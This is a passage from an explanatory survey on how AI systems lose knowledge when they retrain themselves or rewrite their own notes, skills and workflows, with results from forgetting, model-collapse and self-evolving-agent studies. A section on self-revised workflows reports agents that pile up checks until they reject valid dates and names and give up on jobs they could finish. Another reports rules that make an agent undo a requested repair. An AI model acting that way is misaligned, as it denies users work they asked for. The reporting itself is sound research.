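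In those experiments, some old or similar examples brought the ability back. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that some facts disappeared and then partly returned while a model trained only on new facts. They taught a small language model about two groups of fictitious people. For each kind of question, such as a person's home town, they split the possible answers into two halves, and took group A's answers from one half and group B's from the other. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

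Recall of group A's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then declined slowly. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of both groups' facts declined slowly, without the initial collapse.

Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified model of memory. A network converts each question into a list of numbers, called its representation, and uses that to pick an answer. Questions about home towns have similar wording, so their representations share a component. Early training on the new people mostly pushes this shared component towards the answers in the new facts, and every old representation moves with it by about the same amount. The network then picks the new answers over group A's, although the differences that distinguish one person in group A from another have hardly changed.

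The recovery depends on normalization, which rescales each representation to a fixed length. A larger common shift leaves less of that length for the details of each person. Once the model has learned the new people's details, the shift makes their answers harder to pick out too, so further training reduces it and group A's facts become readable again. In the simplified model, the collapse was permanent without normalization. The slow decline instead comes from small changes that differ from fact to fact and keep accumulating. When the researchers subtracted the average shift from the language model's outputs, the collapse vanished but the slow decline remained.

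They repeated the test on OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion weights, tracking facts it had answered correctly beforehand. When the model learned about fictitious people with randomly chosen employers and cities, its recall of the old facts fell sharply, recovered and then gradually declined. When it learned which companies made certain real products, its recall of the old facts never recovered, even after it could recall every new fact. They then removed the strongest direction from the change in each of the model's weight tables. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edited model lost some of the new facts, but it still recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when its accuracy on the new facts was the same.

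This is good evidence that many of the facts were still stored. It is less certain why they came back in one case and not the other. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product gives a clue to its maker, so the common shift stays useful and training never undoes it. But the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways, and they tested only one model.

### How long hidden knowledge lasts

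In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long knowledge survives after a model stops showing it. They trained models on strings from an artificial grammar, and then on strings that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped generating strings that used the other half. Yet when an omitted rule appeared in the input, the models still treated it as equivalent to the remaining rules with the same meaning, and correctly predicted what came next. This ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

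Luo and colleagues trace the slow loss, called representational drift, to noise. Each training step uses a random batch of examples, so it moves the weights partly in a consistent direction and partly at random. After n steps at learning rate η, the consistent part has moved the weights a distance proportional to ηn, while the random part has moved them only in proportion to η√n because its steps partly cancel. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the number of steps before a model stops producing the deleted rules, but quadruple the number before it stops understanding them. Experiments at three learning rates matched both predictions.

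A further test changed the loss so that rules the model had already suppressed no longer produced a gradient, but the drift continued on the same schedule. New data can therefore destroy old knowledge without contradicting it. By the curvature formula, damage rises with the squared distance from the old minimum, so even aimless movement of the weights does harm that builds up with every step.

Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that had learned English and French and then trained only on English. It stopped writing French well before step 100. If training on French resumed before about step 100, the model recovered the language immediately, but after that it relearned French much more slowly. English and Turkish gave similar results. In two models that write code, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, they saw the two stages only in some cases.

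Ordinary tests can miss the point at which hidden knowledge is erased. If nightly training has already cut a coding assistant's score on an old task to zero, the score will stay at zero while the underlying knowledge decays. A month later, the developer may need full retraining to restore a skill that a few examples would have restored earlier.

Image classifiers show the same gap between what a network stores and what it outputs. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) measured this gap with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell old categories apart using the network's internal representations. Replay, which mixes earlier examples into later training, preserved these representations even with only a few stored examples. Preserving the accuracy of the network's own outputs took far more, and the gap closed only when training replayed nearly all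 the old data. Pretrained networks lost very little from their representations even with minimal replay.

Without replay, the signal that remained from old categories was fragile. Lanzillotta and colleagues prove that, late in training, this signal lies in directions that the new task no longer uses. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, then gradually erases it. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay setting of 0.001, for example, the signal would halve about every 69,000 steps. Turning weight decay off may not preserve the signal, because weight decay also limits the growth of the new categories' representations, which would otherwise overwhelm it.

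### Is interference fundamental?

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that interference may not be fundamental, partly because much old knowledge can be decoded from inside networks that seem to have lost it. It also points out that wider networks have gradients that are sparser and closer to perpendicular across tasks. In the linear theory, perpendicular tasks don't interfere with each other.

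Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) provide more direct support in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They trained a model with two million weights to add numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, and finally to add modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, the model lost its ability to do the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. In a second run, they saved a copy of the model before each new task, had the copy generate examples of the earlier tasks, and mixed these into the training. The model then forgot nothing. The same method almost eliminated forgetting when Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion weights, learned Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. On this view, networks forget because their training on new tasks leaves out the old ones, and developers can add the old tasks back to the training without having stored any old data.

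This convincingly rebuts the claim that new learning must always destroy old knowledge, but it doesn't show that nothing is lost. The Llama result is an average over three tests of science and general knowledge, so it bears on whether overall performance falls, not on whether performance on each task is retained. Gains may hide losses, as they did in Cho and colleagues' medical-exam experiment. Even in the biography experiment, where most of the forgetting was spurious, about 4% of the old answers did not come back.

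Capacity sets a firmer limit. In the same paper, Marek and colleagues trained small models on a mixture of English and Spanish and then on Spanish alone, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text they had generated themselves. A model that had seen 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. A model with six million weights that had seen 17,000 tokens per weight was already nearly full, and its English got worse as its Spanish improved. Estimates of what a language model can store range from two to four bits per weight. Developers who want small models that are cheap to run sometimes train them on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, so models in use may already be close to their limit. A model that has reached its limit can learn new facts only by overwriting old ones, however carefully its developers train it.

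## How much do language models lose when they retrain themselves?

Measured losses range from about 1% of test items to almost all of a model's ability at the task it is training on. Few researchers have tracked a model through many revisions on training data it wrote itself, so some of the best measurements come from developers' ordinary training, and others from chains of models in which each learns from the previous one's output.

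### A model that writes its own training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built SEAL, a system in which a language model writes the material for its own next update. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights. The model reads a passage and writes a list of the passage's implications, called a self-edit. Brief training on this list updates the model's weights. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy is the reward for writing the list.

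Zweiger and colleagues also trained the model to write better lists, in two rounds. In each round, the model wrote five lists for each of 50 passages. The researchers trained three copies of the model on each list, using different random seeds, and kept the best list for each passage. They then trained the model to produce lists like those 50. Each round took 750 small training runs and about six hours on two high-end processors.

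Before any training, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised accuracy only to 33.5%. Training on its own lists raised accuracy to 39.7% before the practice rounds and 47.0% after them, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with lists written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

The reward covers only questions about the current passage, so it does not penalize a self-edit for damaging other knowledge. To measure this damage, Zweiger and colleagues gave the model eight passages in sequence and, after each self-edit, retested it on every passage so far. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually as edits accumulated but never collapsed completely (standard errors were two to four percentage points).

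The model is unlikely to have forgotten for lack of capacity, because it still answered 43.8% of the questions about 200 passages when it trained on self-edits for all of them in one run. Training on one thing after another seems to have caused the loss, as with the sums in 1989. *STABLE* (2025), a follow-up to SEAL, attributes the loss to edits taking effect without being checked first. The test also covered only eight edits, which is very few for a system meant to keep learning.

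### Getting worse at a task that never changed

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* reports losses even without new material like the passages in SEAL. In this June 2026 study, Jianzhe Lin of Meta trained Qwen-2.5-7B on programming problems. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a grader ran them and gave a reward of 1 to those that worked and 0 to the rest. REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning method, then adjusted the model's weights to make the rewarded programs more likely.

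Lin used a single run to show the shape of the collapse. The share of problems the model solved in one attempt rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 training steps, then fell to near zero by step 200. The dataset and objective stayed the same throughout.

Lin proposes that early training makes the model use good habits more often, while later training narrows it to brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards. Its solutions then become less varied, and its general programming ability suffers. This explanation is plausible, but the main experiments don't test it directly because they tracked only the success rate.

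Restarting training from saved versions of this run hints at when the damage became hard to undo. After 20 more steps, the version from step 50 scored 81% and the version from step 100 scored 77%, but the version from step 150 fell from 41% to zero.

A common precaution is to penalise the model for moving too far from a reference copy. The study compared no penalty, a fixed penalty and a growing one, running three 50-step training campaigns with each. The second and third campaigns in each set started from the weights that the previous one had produced. All nine campaigns peaked at 94% or higher, but eight ended at 22% or below. Without a penalty, the three campaigns ended at 6%, 75% and 22%. With the fixed penalty they ended at 7%, 10% and 8%, and with the growing one at 0%, 6% and 0%.

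Lin suggests that the penalty tied the model to the damaged version from which each campaign began. This can't explain the first campaign, which began from an undamaged model and still ended at 7% and 0%. The comparison also has no error ranges. The study describes the penalties as constraints on parameters, but they limited changes in the model's output probabilities, so the failure is weak evidence about methods that protect individual weights.

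The larger experiment chained ten campaigns of 20 steps each and repeated the whole chain with different random seeds. It also tested two remedies. Early stopping continues from the best saved version and ends the next campaign three steps after the point at which the previous one peaked, within limits. GRPO, a variant of reinforcement learning, scores each program relative to the average for its group of attempts. The untrained 7B model scored 25.0%. After ten campaigns the scores were:

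| Training method | Runs | Average final score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 5 | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 3 | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% |
| GRPO | 5 | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% |
| GRPO with early stopping | 3 | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% |

Both remedies recovered most of the loss, but no average in the table reaches the untrained model's score. Combining them was no safer, as one of the three combined runs fell from 33–34% after its eighth and ninth campaigns to zero after its tenth. A smaller model with three billion weights ended at 4.9% under REINFORCE and 8.2% with early stopping. Its best result was 9.5% with CARE, a method that selected what to carry forward after each campaign.

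The table may overstate the typical loss. Under REINFORCE, the average campaign peaked at 34.3% and ended at 16.6%, but much of that gap may come from comparing the last score with the best of 20 noisy ones. If each score came from one attempt at each of a campaign's 30 held-out problems, a model with a constant 25% success rate would show a gap of about 15 points between its best and last scores. However, one 50-step campaign fell from 100% to 6%, which is too far for chance to explain.

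Other results in the same study are milder. In five runs of three 50-step campaigns, REINFORCE ended at an average of 22.5%, close to the untrained score. On a second set of tests, 7B models that had been through five campaigns scored 41.5%, above the 34.2% of an untrained 32B model. Continued training on one task can clearly destroy the ability it first improved, but a fall to near zero is probably not the usual result.

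A model's benchmark score can rise even as the model gets worse in other ways. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) found that models that improved on benchmarks through repeated self-training also produced less varied answers and did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

### Gains and losses item by item

The broadest item-level measurements come from Harmon and colleagues, who compared almost 30 models before and after further training on 12 public benchmarks. Developers chose this training, so the models were not revising themselves. But a self-revising system would probably use the same methods, namely more training on text, fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning. After the correction for lucky guesses, some of the results were:

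| Model | Further training | Items lost | Items gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7B | Following instructions | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B | Following instructions | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | Text about programming | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Text about mathematics | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| QwQ, 32B | Step-by-step reasoning | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| LIMO, 32B | Reasoning, on a small dataset | 2.6% | 6.2% |
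| OpenMath2, 8B | Mathematics, on a large dataset | 28.8% | 4.2% |

The Llama model's average rose by only 0.6 points, although its results changed on more than a fifth of the items. It lost 7.3% of the mathematics items and gained 19.3%. In the group labelled "culture", it lost 25.3% and gained 3.9%. That group has only two tests, on sports and film recommendations, so it is a narrow basis for claims about cultural knowledge. Still, most of the models trained for instructions or reasoning showed the same pattern, with large gains in mathematics and their heaviest losses in culture or general knowledge.

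OpenMath2 is the worst case in the study, having lost more than half of what it knew before training. Training on a mix of subjects seemed to do less harm than training on one, although Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the differences among heavily trained models. If that pattern holds, an assistant that trains every night on its own successes in one narrow job is at particular risk of losing knowledge.

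Some of these losses probably came from how the models formatted their answers. The programming models mentioned earlier added code to their answers, and another model kept answering with a number when the test asked for the letter of an option.

Random variation between test runs probably accounts for little of the total. INTELLECT-2, a 32B model, lost 1.3% of items and gained 1.4%, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training had hardly changed it. If so, its results suggest that chance adds only about one percentage point for a strong model. Weaker models vary more and also seem to forget more. When developers gave three sizes of Qwen the same light reasoning training, the 7B model lost 7.7% of items, the 14B model 5.3% and the 32B model 3.9%.

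Overall, Harmon and colleagues found much less forgetting than they had expected from the continual-learning literature. But their figures mostly describe one careful stage of training, and a self-revising system may go through hundreds.

### When each generation learns from the last

A model that trains on its own output also changes the data that later versions learn from. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as a decline in generative models' performance as later generations train on more and more generated data. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2024. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), they found that models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose information about the original data.

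Models that retrain on their own output are especially likely to lose rare items. Suppose a model reproduces the frequencies in its training set of 1,000 sentences, and one kind of sentence makes up one in 1,000 of all real sentences. A random training set has a 37% chance of containing no sentence of that kind, in which case the model never produces one, and neither does any later model that trains only on its output. If each generation trains on 1,000 sentences from the previous one, there is about an 84% chance that this kind of sentence has disappeared by the tenth generation. A coding assistant that trained only on its own past repairs could lose unusual repairs in the same way.

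This differs from the gradient interference described earlier, because knowledge can disappear even if every generation starts from fresh random weights and has nothing to overwrite. Finite samples are only one cause of this loss. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* lists two more: a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version of the model.

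Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that earlier studies had mostly discarded the old data in each round. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. The loss on held-out stories rose round after round for every model size when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

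The accumulating models also had more data to train on, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control in which the generated data replaced the old data but grew to the same total size. Performance still got worse, though more slowly. Both keeping the original stories and having more data therefore mattered.

They explain the difference with a linear model. Let the error after the first round be one unit. If each new dataset replaces the last, every round adds an independent sampling error of the same size, so after n rounds the error is n units. If the datasets accumulate, the n-th dataset makes up only 1/n of the total. Its sampling error moves the model 1/n as far, and squared error grows by 1/n². After n rounds the error is

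1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, it is 10 units with replacement and 1.55 with accumulation. In the control condition, each round adds 1/n instead of 1/n², which gives 2.93 units after ten rounds and has no upper limit.

Accumulation worked less well for one kind of image generator that Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on photographs of faces. Its test error kept rising, although much more slowly than with replacement. The faces it generated still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

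Later work disputes how much accumulation helps. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one analysis in which collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed, and another in which accumulation only delays it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* points out that the growing share of generated data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. The disagreement is partly about what counts as avoiding collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues require only that the error stay below some limit, so a model can meet their standard and still be worse than its first version.

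*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes repeated training as a random walk of the model's parameters and examines how large each round's sample must be to prevent collapse. In the simplest case, a round with m examples adds an error proportional to 1/m. The total error stays bounded if the sample size grows fast enough, for example with the square of the round number, but not if it stays constant. The paper also finds that any systematic bias in the estimates speeds up the collapse.

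Adding fresh real data in every round helps, but a little may not be enough. *ForTIFAI* (2025) simulates collapse when new human-written data keeps arriving but makes up a shrinking share of the total. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies models that generate data by gradually removing noise. When only 10% of each round's training data was fresh, the generated samples moved further from the true distribution with every round.

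Discarding the original data is therefore the most dangerous choice for a self-revising system. But most of these experiments used generated data without checking it first. An assistant that trains only on repairs that pass their tests gets new information from those tests, so its errors may accumulate more slowly than in a system that learns from everything it writes. Such a filter still does not make training safe, since Qwen-2.5-7B also learned from tested programs and improved before it collapsed.

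### Which conditions fail

Reinforcement learning on programming problems and replacing real data with generated data both violated aggregate monotonicity. They therefore violated per-task retention too, since a total can't fall unless some task gets worse. Accumulating real and generated data preserved aggregate monotonicity in the language models that Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested, but in their linear theory the expected error still rises every round, by ever smaller amounts. That violates the rule that quality must never decrease, but satisfies a rule that limits the total loss to a fixed amount.

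Every model in the table from Harmon and colleagues failed per-task retention on the test items. The four models trained for instructions or reasoning kept aggregate monotonicity, but Qwen2.5-Coder, Qwen2.5-Math and OpenMath2 did not. The models in *Progress or Regress?* kept it on the benchmarks, but would have failed if the score had also included unfamiliar problems and given them enough weight.

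SEAL failed the condition that covers only earlier tasks, because its average accuracy on earlier passages fell. Its total over old and new passages may still have risen, since each self-edit also taught the model about a new passage.

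## Can a system lose knowledge when its weights never change?

An agent can lose most of its ability at one kind of work by rewriting its own harness (the instructions, tools and control code around the model), even though the model's weights never change. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) started with a simple coding agent that solved 82% of 50 software repair tasks. They revised the agent on those tasks using Meta-Harness, a method that repeatedly proposes and tests harness changes, and it then solved 94% of them. After five rounds of revision on a different job, adding new features to software, the agent solved only 32% of the original repairs.

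Training damages old knowledge because different tasks share weights. In a harness, tasks share text and code, such as a page of notes, a limited store of skills or a rule that applies to every task. An edit that helps with one task also changes what the model reads or what the harness lets it do on the next task.

### Notes that shrink

Many agents revise their notes by having the model read the old page and write a new one. Whatever the model leaves out is lost unless the harness keeps a backup. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) reports an extreme case from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. At step 60 the agent's notes were 18,282 tokens long and its accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no accumulated notes. The paper calls this context collapse.

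Its remedy is to keep the notes as a list of separate entries instead of rewriting the whole page. The model proposes only a few additions or corrections at a time, and ordinary code merges them into the list, so entries the model doesn't mention stay unchanged. Each entry includes a count of how often it has helped or misled the agent, and the harness occasionally removes duplicates. This makes a sudden collapse much less likely, although pruning can still remove something useful.

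Notes can also shrink gradually when they have a maximum length. *GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA, a method that rewrites a shared section of an agent's instructions, with a limit of 4,200 characters. At one point, lessons about asking users for missing details took up 49.4% of the text. After the agent practiced another kind of work, their share fell to 22.4%, and accuracy on the earlier work fell from 73.3% to 66.7%. The loss of text is clear, but the fall in accuracy is weak evidence by itself because it amounts to only two of 30 test tasks.

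*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* measured the effect of note revision over more problems. Two frozen models built up notes on three kinds of mathematics problem and then revised them while practicing geometry. The researchers tested each model on 200 held-out problems of each earlier kind, for 1,200 answers in all. Average accuracy fell from 83.9% before the geometry practice to 81.6% after it, a loss of about 28 correct answers. The models had deleted and rewritten old notes, and had added new ones that competed with them. This small drop violates the condition that average performance on earlier tasks must not fall.

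### Skills pushed out of a full store

The same study tested agents that save procedures as skills. The agent practiced 500 problems each in algebra, geometry and number theory, in that order. At intervals, a designer model analyzed the agent's failures and added up to three new skills to a store that held at most 30. Once the store was full, the harness deleted the skills that the agent had used least, so ten updates could replace the entire store.

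For each problem, the agent retrieves the five skills that match it best. When practice moves from algebra to geometry, the algebra skills no longer match, so their usage counts stop rising while the counts for new skills grow. The harness eventually deletes the algebra skills because they have the lowest counts. If algebra problems then return, the agent has to solve them without those skills or relearn the skills.

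Past use is a poor guide to how much a skill will matter. A coding assistant might need its script for closing the yearly accounts only in December, and by then it could have deleted the script to make room for 30 everyday ones. The deletion may barely lower a score weighted by how often jobs occur, but it violates per-task retention.

### Rules that are too broad

Adding a rule can do as much damage as deleting a note. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the worst results came when an agent that had learned to repair programs moved on to writing tests for them. After five rounds of revision for the new task, its repair score had fallen by 98% with Meta-Harness and by 100% with a second method, AHE.

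The two jobs start from similar bug reports but need different results. A good test for a bug fails on the faulty program and passes on the repaired one. The revised instructions therefore told the agent to write a test, repair the program temporarily to check that the test passed, and then undo the repair. This is sensible for an agent whose job is to write tests, but an agent that follows the same instructions when asked to repair the program will undo the repair it was asked to make.

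Zhao and colleagues examined 520 runs and the changes to the harness to find out why some tasks went from solved to unsolved. They linked 87.1% of these cases to new checks and submission requirements, such as a rule that the agent may submit only tests, and another 8.2% to changes in the order of work. The damage was smaller when the two jobs were more alike. For example, repairing a program and adding a feature both involve changing its code, and an agent that moved from repairs to features lost 29% of its repair score with AHE and 66% with Meta-Harness.

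These agents had probably not lost the underlying skill, since the frozen model could still write the repairs. Adding a condition to the rule, such as "only when the request is for tests", might restore most of the score. As with the conflicting tasks in the two-weight model, the agent can do both jobs only if it has some way to identify which one it faces. The request usually makes this clear, but the rule applies regardless of the request.

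An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how much the wording of a rule can matter. They sent a model the same request twice, asking it to improve the instructions for an agent that handles personnel records. The first reply tied every rule to a specific action or phrase, such as creating a new personnel case. It raised the average score on four practice tasks from 75 to 93.75 and hurt none of them. The second applied its rules whenever a request named people, groups or services, and always told the agent to finish any pending changes before replying. It helped one task and hurt the other three, and the average fell to 68.75. (A model assigned these scores, using a checklist.)

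### Workflows that grow until they reject valid actions

A workflow can get worse through repairs that are each reasonable. Suppose an agent fails a long job because one step passes on a badly formatted date. The harness adds a check on dates, then one on customer names after the next failure, and keeps adding checks as other failures occur. Each check prevents a real error, but together they start to reject unusual dates and names that are correct. The agent then falls back on a cautious reply or gives up on a job it could have finished.

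*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* found this pattern in EvoAgentX, a system that rewrites its own workflow. The system handled customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The researchers built a starting workflow on 68 simple tasks, then let the system revise it for up to three rounds using a fifth of the complex tasks. A model read the failed runs and rewrote the workflow to prevent similar failures. The workflow became much longer, with extra checks and detours.

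With GPT-5.1 as the optimizer, the revised workflow solved an average of 41.8% of the simple tasks. A second version, revised with a method meant to preserve old abilities, solved 52.8%. Both scores come from after the revision, so the 11-point gap doesn't measure how much the first workflow forgot. The paper describes a decline from the starting workflow, but its tables don't include that workflow's score on simple tasks. A starting score of 60% would mean that both versions lost ability, but with a starting score of 45%, the first would have lost a little and the second would have gained.

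The gap is also uncertain. The averages weight the three businesses equally, but they correspond to 27 and 35 of 68 tasks solved, in a single round of testing. If the two results were independent, a gap of eight tasks would be about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The longer workflow also did worse on the complex tasks, at 23.9% against 33.4%. This suggests that it was simply a poor workflow, and that learning harder tasks did not require doing worse on simple ones.

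### Penalizing changes to what worked

The preservation method in that study, Capability-Preserving Evolution, gives each revision two goals. It chooses the new version R that minimizes

L(R) + λΩ(R, R_old),

where L is the loss on the new tasks and Ω measures how far the revision departs from whatever supported the old ones. The number λ sets the balance. At zero the system considers only the new tasks, and at very high values it hardly changes at all.

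For weights, Ω is a formula:

Ω = ½ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)².

Here θᵢ is a weight and Fᵢ estimates how important it was to earlier tasks, so changing an important weight incurs a larger penalty. For the other parts of a system, Ω is a label for practical rules. The workflow version reminds the optimizer of the starting workflow's goals, output requirements and ways of avoiding known mistakes. The skill version merges similar skills to free up space and protects those that have proved useful. The memory version protects notes that have repeatedly helped the agent reach answers it judged correct.

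The study also proves that, for small changes, an upper limit on the damage to old tasks is inversely proportional to the square of λ. Doubling λ cuts the limit to a quarter but also roughly halves the size of the revision, so the system learns less. The proof applies only if Ω penalizes every change that the old tasks are sensitive to. Like the curvature formula, it holds strictly only for weights.

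In the test of the method on weights, two models trained on their own correct explanations of exam questions in anatomy, then biochemistry, then dentistry. The table compares their scores on earlier tasks after ordinary revision and after revision with the preservation method.

| What changed | Earlier task | Model | Ordinary revision | With preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Simple service tasks | GPT-5.1 | 41.8% | 52.8% |
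| Workflow | Simple service tasks | GPT-5 nano | 46.8% | 55.7% |
| Skills | Algebra | GPT-5 nano | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| Skills | Algebra | GPT-4o mini | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| Weights | Anatomy | Qwen3-0.6B | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| Weights | Anatomy | Llama3.2-3B | 68.9% | 70.3% |
| Notes | Three kinds of mathematics | Average of two | 81.6% | 83.3% |

Outside the workflow tests, the differences are small. With at most 1,000 algebra problems, for example, a gap of 1.6 or 1.8 points is about what chance would produce. But the preservation method scored higher in 26 of the study's 30 comparisons and tied in the other four, which is better evidence that it helps. Even with preservation, accuracy on the earlier mathematics problems fell by about half a point from 83.9% before revision, so the method doesn't guarantee that nothing gets worse.

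### Would keeping every old note help?

Storage is cheap, so an agent could keep every note and search for the relevant ones. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a method much like this called ReasoningBank. It turns finished jobs into notes, stores them, and shows the agent the note that best matches its current job.

In one experiment, an agent running on Gemini 3.6 Flash practiced 50 jobs in which users left out necessary details that it had to ask for. This raised its accuracy on such jobs by 12.5 points. It then practiced 50 jobs with the same tools, but this time users supplied every necessary detail and unnecessary questions counted against it. Afterward, its accuracy on the first kind of job was only 4.5 points above where it had started.

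The new notes interfered with retrieving the old ones. A request to book a flight looks much the same with or without a date, so the best match may be a note to go ahead without asking. Chen and colleagues call this retrieval collision. If each kind of job supplied half of the matching notes, and the wrong ones were useless but not harmful, about half of the original gain, or 6.25 points, would remain. The actual remaining gain was close to that, at 4.5 points.

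Keeping the notes did reduce forgetting. By comparison, GEPA, which rewrites its instructions, gained 15.5 points on the first kind of job and then lost 13 of them. ReasoningBank also avoided forgetting altogether when the jobs looked very different from one another, as with science experiments, software tools and database queries. Its advantage on the science experiments grew from 1.9 to 5.3 points while it practiced the other two. But it sometimes retrieved irrelevant notes for work it hadn't practiced yet. After the science practice, its accuracy on the software tools was 1.2 points below where it started.

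Old notes can also become wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on PAST-Bench, which tests what an agent remembers from one session to the next. On three groups of multi-step procedures, two methods that mostly accumulate notes scored 0.53 and 0.46 out of 1 for handling updates correctly, because they kept outdated instructions. Two methods that rewrite their notes aggressively scored 0.84 and 0.82. However, the rewriting methods did worse on the tasks overall and had the worst possible score for putting unwanted material into memory, while the accumulating methods had the best. Three groups are too few for the exact figures to mean much, but neither approach was clearly safe.

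How and when an agent searches its notes also matters. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that retrieval becomes less reliable during a long job because the history mixes finished steps and outdated information with what remains to be done. The paper's system, Recuris, keeps a short list of goals and marks each as pending, done or blocked. In customer-service tasks, when the model drafts an action that would change a record, the harness holds the action back, looks up the skill for it, and lets the model reconsider.

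On customer-service tasks for a shop, Recuris raised the success rate of Claude Opus 5 from 72.4% to 87.9%. Across its tests, Recuris had the largest advantage over an agent without it on the longest tasks, at 32.2 points. These comparisons cover the whole system, including its skills and goal list, so they don't show how much of the gain came from better retrieval.

Keeping every note therefore prevents erasure and lets an agent restore an earlier version, but it doesn't ensure per-task retention. The agent also has to determine when each note applies and which notes are out of date.

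### GUARD and its claim of steady improvement

GUARD, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, tries to write such conditions automatically. Before an agent attempts a practice job, a model reads the request and the tool descriptions and writes a checklist of yes-or-no requirements. After the job, a program checks the agent's actions in a copy of the working environment and the model grades the remaining items, without anyone supplying the correct answers.

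GUARD then decides which requirements most need attention:

priority = fall in pass rate since the previous version + current failure rate.

With one run of each version, a requirement that the last edit broke has a priority of 1 + 1 = 2. A requirement that the agent has never met has a priority of 1, and a requirement that it meets has a priority of 0. The model receives these priorities and writes two or more candidate edits. If an earlier rule has caused damage, GUARD prompts the model to narrow the rule by adding a condition instead of deleting it.

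GUARD tests the candidates on the same practice jobs and accepts the best one only if the average score rises by more than the average damage. It counts a task as damaged only if its score falls by more than 15 points out of 100. Ignoring smaller falls, if G is the total gain and D the total loss over n tasks, the rule requires (G − D)/n > D/n, so gains must be more than twice the losses. GUARD can therefore accept a candidate that damages a task if enough others improve. For changing sequences of work, Zhang and colleagues used a stricter version. If an edit damaged any task, this version rejected it unless a narrower rewrite damaged at most one task and still passed the rule.

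Zhang and colleagues tested GUARD on the four sequences of work from Chen and colleagues, with Gemini 4 in every role. The agent practiced 30 jobs at each of 12 stages and faced 30 held-out tasks of each kind. The average gain across sequences rose at every checkpoint, as Zhang and colleagues claim, but the averages for individual sequences rose at six of the 12 stages and did not change at the other six. In the longest sequence, the average went from 70.8% to 71.7%, 71.7%, 74.2% and 74.2%.

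Two features of the test help explain why scores didn't fall. GUARD keeps separate notes for each database or set of tools and loads only the matching ones, so practice on a new database can't change what the agent reads when it returns to an old one. The researchers also reused a task's earlier result whenever the agent's notes for that task hadn't changed. This sensibly avoids mistaking chance for forgetting, but it also means those scores couldn't fall. In the hardest cases, two conflicting kinds of work used the same tools. GUARD rejected the later edit, which preserved its old ability but kept it from learning the new work.

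A version of GUARD with a single set of notes also showed no forgetting after practice, so keeping separate notes does not fully explain why GUARD avoided it. The single-set version finished at 72.4% on average, the same as GEPA, compared with 73.2% for the full system and 69.9% for an agent that never revised anything. The full system's lead over GEPA is about three tasks out of 360, too few to show that GUARD is better in general.

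The averages also hide some losses. Zhang and colleagues measure forgetting on a kind of work only after the agent has practiced it. Before that practice, GUARD scored an average of about 1.9 points lower than the unrevised agent on the later kinds of work. The results therefore support aggregate monotonicity for each sequence's average on these tests, but not per-task retention.

On calendar tasks from EvoHarnessBench, GUARD raised accuracy from 71.9% to 80.8%. The whole improvement came from its first edit, because GUARD rejected the edits proposed at the next two stages. The 80.8% result came from the last of five configurations the researchers tried on the same 43 test tasks. The five averaged 77.1%, which is probably a fairer estimate of the method's accuracy.

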